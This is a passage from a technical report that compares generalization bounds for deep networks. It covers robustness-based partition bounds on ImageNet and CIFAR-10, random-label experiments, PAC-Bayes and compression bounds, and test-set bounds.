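To make the cells, Than and colleagues picked 10,000 images at random from the 50,000 labelled images in ImageNet's validation set and assigned each training image to the nearest of the 10,000. Because the validation set is separate from the training set, the cells are independent of the training sample, as the theory requires. Than and colleagues then used the validation images again to estimate how the loss varies in each cell.

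The table gives four of their bounds at 99% confidence for seven of the networks. The partition bound is the version from *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, which depends on the occupied cells. The local and average-case bounds replace its single $\varepsilon$ with a separate term for each cell. The cell-average bound replaces the training error with the average loss on new examples in each cell, weighted by the cell's share of the training sample. The last column was calculated for this report by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the validation error.

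| Network | Test error | Partition | Local | Average-case | Cell-average | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 | 0.309 |
| VGG-19 | 0.276 | 1.470 | 1.469 | 0.821 | 0.591 | 0.283 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.256 | 1.457 | 1.457 | 0.785 | 0.552 | 0.262 |
| ResNet-101 V1 | 0.226 | 1.401 | 1.400 | 0.688 | 0.528 | 0.233 |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 0.177 | **1.337** | **1.333** | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.184 |
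| Swin-B | 0.164 | 1.347 | 1.345 | 0.563 | 0.456 | 0.171 |
| Swin-B V2 | **0.159** | 1.345 | 1.342 | **0.551** | **0.444** | **0.166** |

The partition bound is vacuous for all 20 networks. For ResNet-18 it is the sum of a training error of 0.21, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a sampling term of 0.32. The local bound is only slightly lower, because almost every cell contains both correct and incorrect predictions. The average-case and cell-average bounds are below 1 for every network.

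All four bounds correlate strongly with accuracy across the 20 networks, with coefficients between −0.967 and −0.993. Since $\varepsilon$ is 1 for every network and the sampling term varies little, the partition bound ranks the networks almost entirely by training error. The partition and local bounds are lowest for ResNet-152 V2, although Swin-B V2 misclassifies fewer new images. The average-case bound ranks the most accurate network first, but only by 0.001, and it places ResNet-152 V2 ahead of Swin-B. The cell-average bound puts networks in the wrong order only when their accuracies differ by about half a percentage point or less.

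### The same images as a test set

The cell-average bound ranks networks well because it is essentially each network's validation error plus a sampling term. For ResNet-18, the weighted cell averages total 0.310, and the validation error is 0.302. The sampling term makes up the remaining 0.315 of the bound.

A bound that uses no cells is much tighter on the same 50,000 images. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends reporting the test-set bound, which treats errors on fresh examples as coin tosses and finds the largest true risk compatible with the observed count. At 99% confidence, the Hoeffding approximation adds 0.7 percentage points to the observed error rate, while the exact binomial calculation adds about 0.5 points for ResNet-18 and 0.4 for Swin-B V2.

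This guarantee assumes that the images were not used to choose the network, but researchers have compared many network designs on the ImageNet validation set. If someone had picked the network from a list of a million candidates by its validation error, correcting for that selection would raise the Hoeffding margin only to 1.4 percentage points.

Estimating the terms of the cell-based bounds from a sample also invalidates their confidence level. With 50,000 validation images in 10,000 cells, each cell has five images on average, one of which is the cell's centre. Than and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are non-vacuous only empirically, because the estimates may differ from the true values.

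In their smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories, one ResNet-18 misclassified 5.8% of the validation images. With 100 cells, the cell-average term was about 0.01 and the sampling term was 0.02. Their sum, 0.03, is about half the validation error, so the computed number is not an upper bound on the error. Than and colleagues note that their estimate of the cell averages tends to be too low.

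In the same experiments, the local bound exceeds 1 for all four partitions that Than and colleagues tried, even with finer cells. As the number of cells rises from 100 to 10,000, the training error plus the local variation term falls from 1.00 to 0.28, but the sampling term rises from 0.02 to 2.30.

Than and colleagues computed the ImageNet bounds for networks that others had already trained, and the CIFAR-10 bounds after training with default settings. Nobody used these bounds to train a network or to set its regularization strength.

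### Networks that fit random labels

Complexity-based bounds have a separate problem with neural networks. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks reached zero training error, but their error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing among ten categories. The same architectures predict well when trained on the true labels, and common forms of regularization did not stop them from fitting the random ones.

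When a class can fit any labels, the Rademacher and VC bounds are both vacuous, even for the real labels.

*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019), gives examples where the bound is vacuous even when it covers only the networks that the training algorithm actually returns. In one of them, a network learns to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with low error on new points. If one moves every training point to the other sphere and gives it that sphere's label, the result looks like an ordinary sample. But the network labels the moved points as if they had not moved, so it gets nearly all of them wrong.

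A uniform convergence bound must hold for every pairing of a typical sample with a network that the algorithm could return. One such pairing is this network with the moved points, where the gap between the sample error and the true risk is close to 1. The network generalizes well, so the bound is loose because of the proof method.

### PAC-Bayes as a weighted complexity penalty

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain such results, but argues that older complexity-based theory does, through bounds that give each classifier its own weight. He writes that deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization".

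The bounds that Wilson uses split the failure probability among single classifiers, as SRM does among classes. Each classifier $h$ in a countable list receives a weight $P(h)$ in advance, and the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the list then satisfies

$$L(h)\ \le\ \hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The penalty depends on the weight of the classifier that training returns, not on how many others the list contains. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a classifier drawn at random from a posterior distribution, replacing $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the weights, apart from small terms. For example, if 1,000 classifiers have equal weight, the term for any one of them is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If 100 of them fit the data equally well and the user draws one of these at random, it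 falls to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

The random-label experiment does not make this bound vacuous on real labels, because a large class can contain classifiers that fit noise as long as their weights are tiny. The bound is still vacuous for the networks that did fit random labels, as it should be. There are $10^m$ ways to label $m$ images with ten categories, and the classifiers' weights add up to at most 1, so those that fit a random labelling have a total weight of at most $10^{-m}$ on average. That weight gives a penalty of about $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2}=1.07$ for any sample size.

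Wilson shows that a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model), like a neural network, can fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well. The model's marginal likelihood, the probability that its prior would generate the training labels, fell as he altered more of the labels. The marginal likelihood corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, so the bound gets worse as the labels get noisier.

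### File size as a penalty

A natural choice is to give more weight $P(h)$ to classifiers with shorter descriptions. If a file of $C$ bits can store the trained network, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2+2\ln C$. Computing the bound requires measuring the training error and the file size.

The file for an ordinary network is too large to give a useful bound. ResNet-50, for example, has 25.6 million parameters, which take about 102 megabytes at 32 bits each. With ImageNet's training set, the penalty is about 15, so the bound is vacuous. The file would have to be about 115 kilobytes for a penalty of 0.5, and about 4.6 kilobytes for a penalty of 0.1.

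Researchers have therefore had to shrink or randomize their networks before computing the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* traces this work. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds by optimizing the posterior over a network's weights. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to bound the error of randomized networks on ImageNet. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues combined compression with fine-tuning to obtain non-vacuous bounds for the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA 2.

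Than and Phan object that these guarantees cover a modified network instead of the one people use, and that the relation between the two is generally uncontrolled. But a user can estimate how often the two networks disagree on new images, without needing labels. The original network's error rate exceeds the modified network's by at most this disagreement rate, so the guarantee carries over with little loss if compression rarely changes the network's answers.

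These bounds influence training more than the robustness-based ones do. Dziugaite and Roy chose their posterior to make the bound small, so the bound determined how much randomness each weight received. The compression methods retrain or fine-tune the network so that it fits in a small file. Neither approach used its bound to set the regularization strength of the original network.

Wilson also uses the theory to recommend a flexible class with a preference for simple solutions. He tested this on polynomial regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients that increases with the power of $x$. On three problems of varying complexity, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 predicted at least as well as unpenalized polynomials of degree 2 and 15 at every sample size he tried. Penalizing higher powers more is a smooth version of choosing a degree by SRM, but the bound does not determine how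 fast the penalty should grow.

### One added constant for thirty networks

The later bound by Than and Phan requires neither compression nor held-out labels. They computed it for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, using 200 cells and a stated confidence of 95%, and all the results were below 1. For a large vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the bound was 40.1% with randomly placed cells and 30.0% with cells built around clusters of validation images.

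The random-label experiment gives another counterexample to the theorem behind these numbers, in addition to the classifier that stores its training examples. For a given partition, the computed bound is the training error plus a constant that depends only on how the images are spread over the cells. The constant is 36.7 percentage points with random cells and 26.5 with clustered ones. A network that fitted random ImageNet labels perfectly would have zero training error, so its bounds would be 36.7% and 26.5%, although its true error with 1,000 categories would be 99.9%.

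Because the constant is the same for every network, the bound ranks networks by training error alone. Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.79 with test error for both quantities. With random cells, the vision transformer above has the lowest bound of all 30 networks. The network with the lowest test error, a RegNet at 11.8%, has a bound 2.1 points higher. (For the other two partitions, nine of the published RegNet and vision transformer values don't match their training errors and appear to be in the wrong rows.)

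Than and Phan also computed the bound for an SVM that sorts news items by topic, trained on about 80,000 examples. Its test error was 2.3%, and its bound was 78%. A test-set bound computed from the roughly 20,000 examples they kept for testing is about 3.1% at the same confidence.
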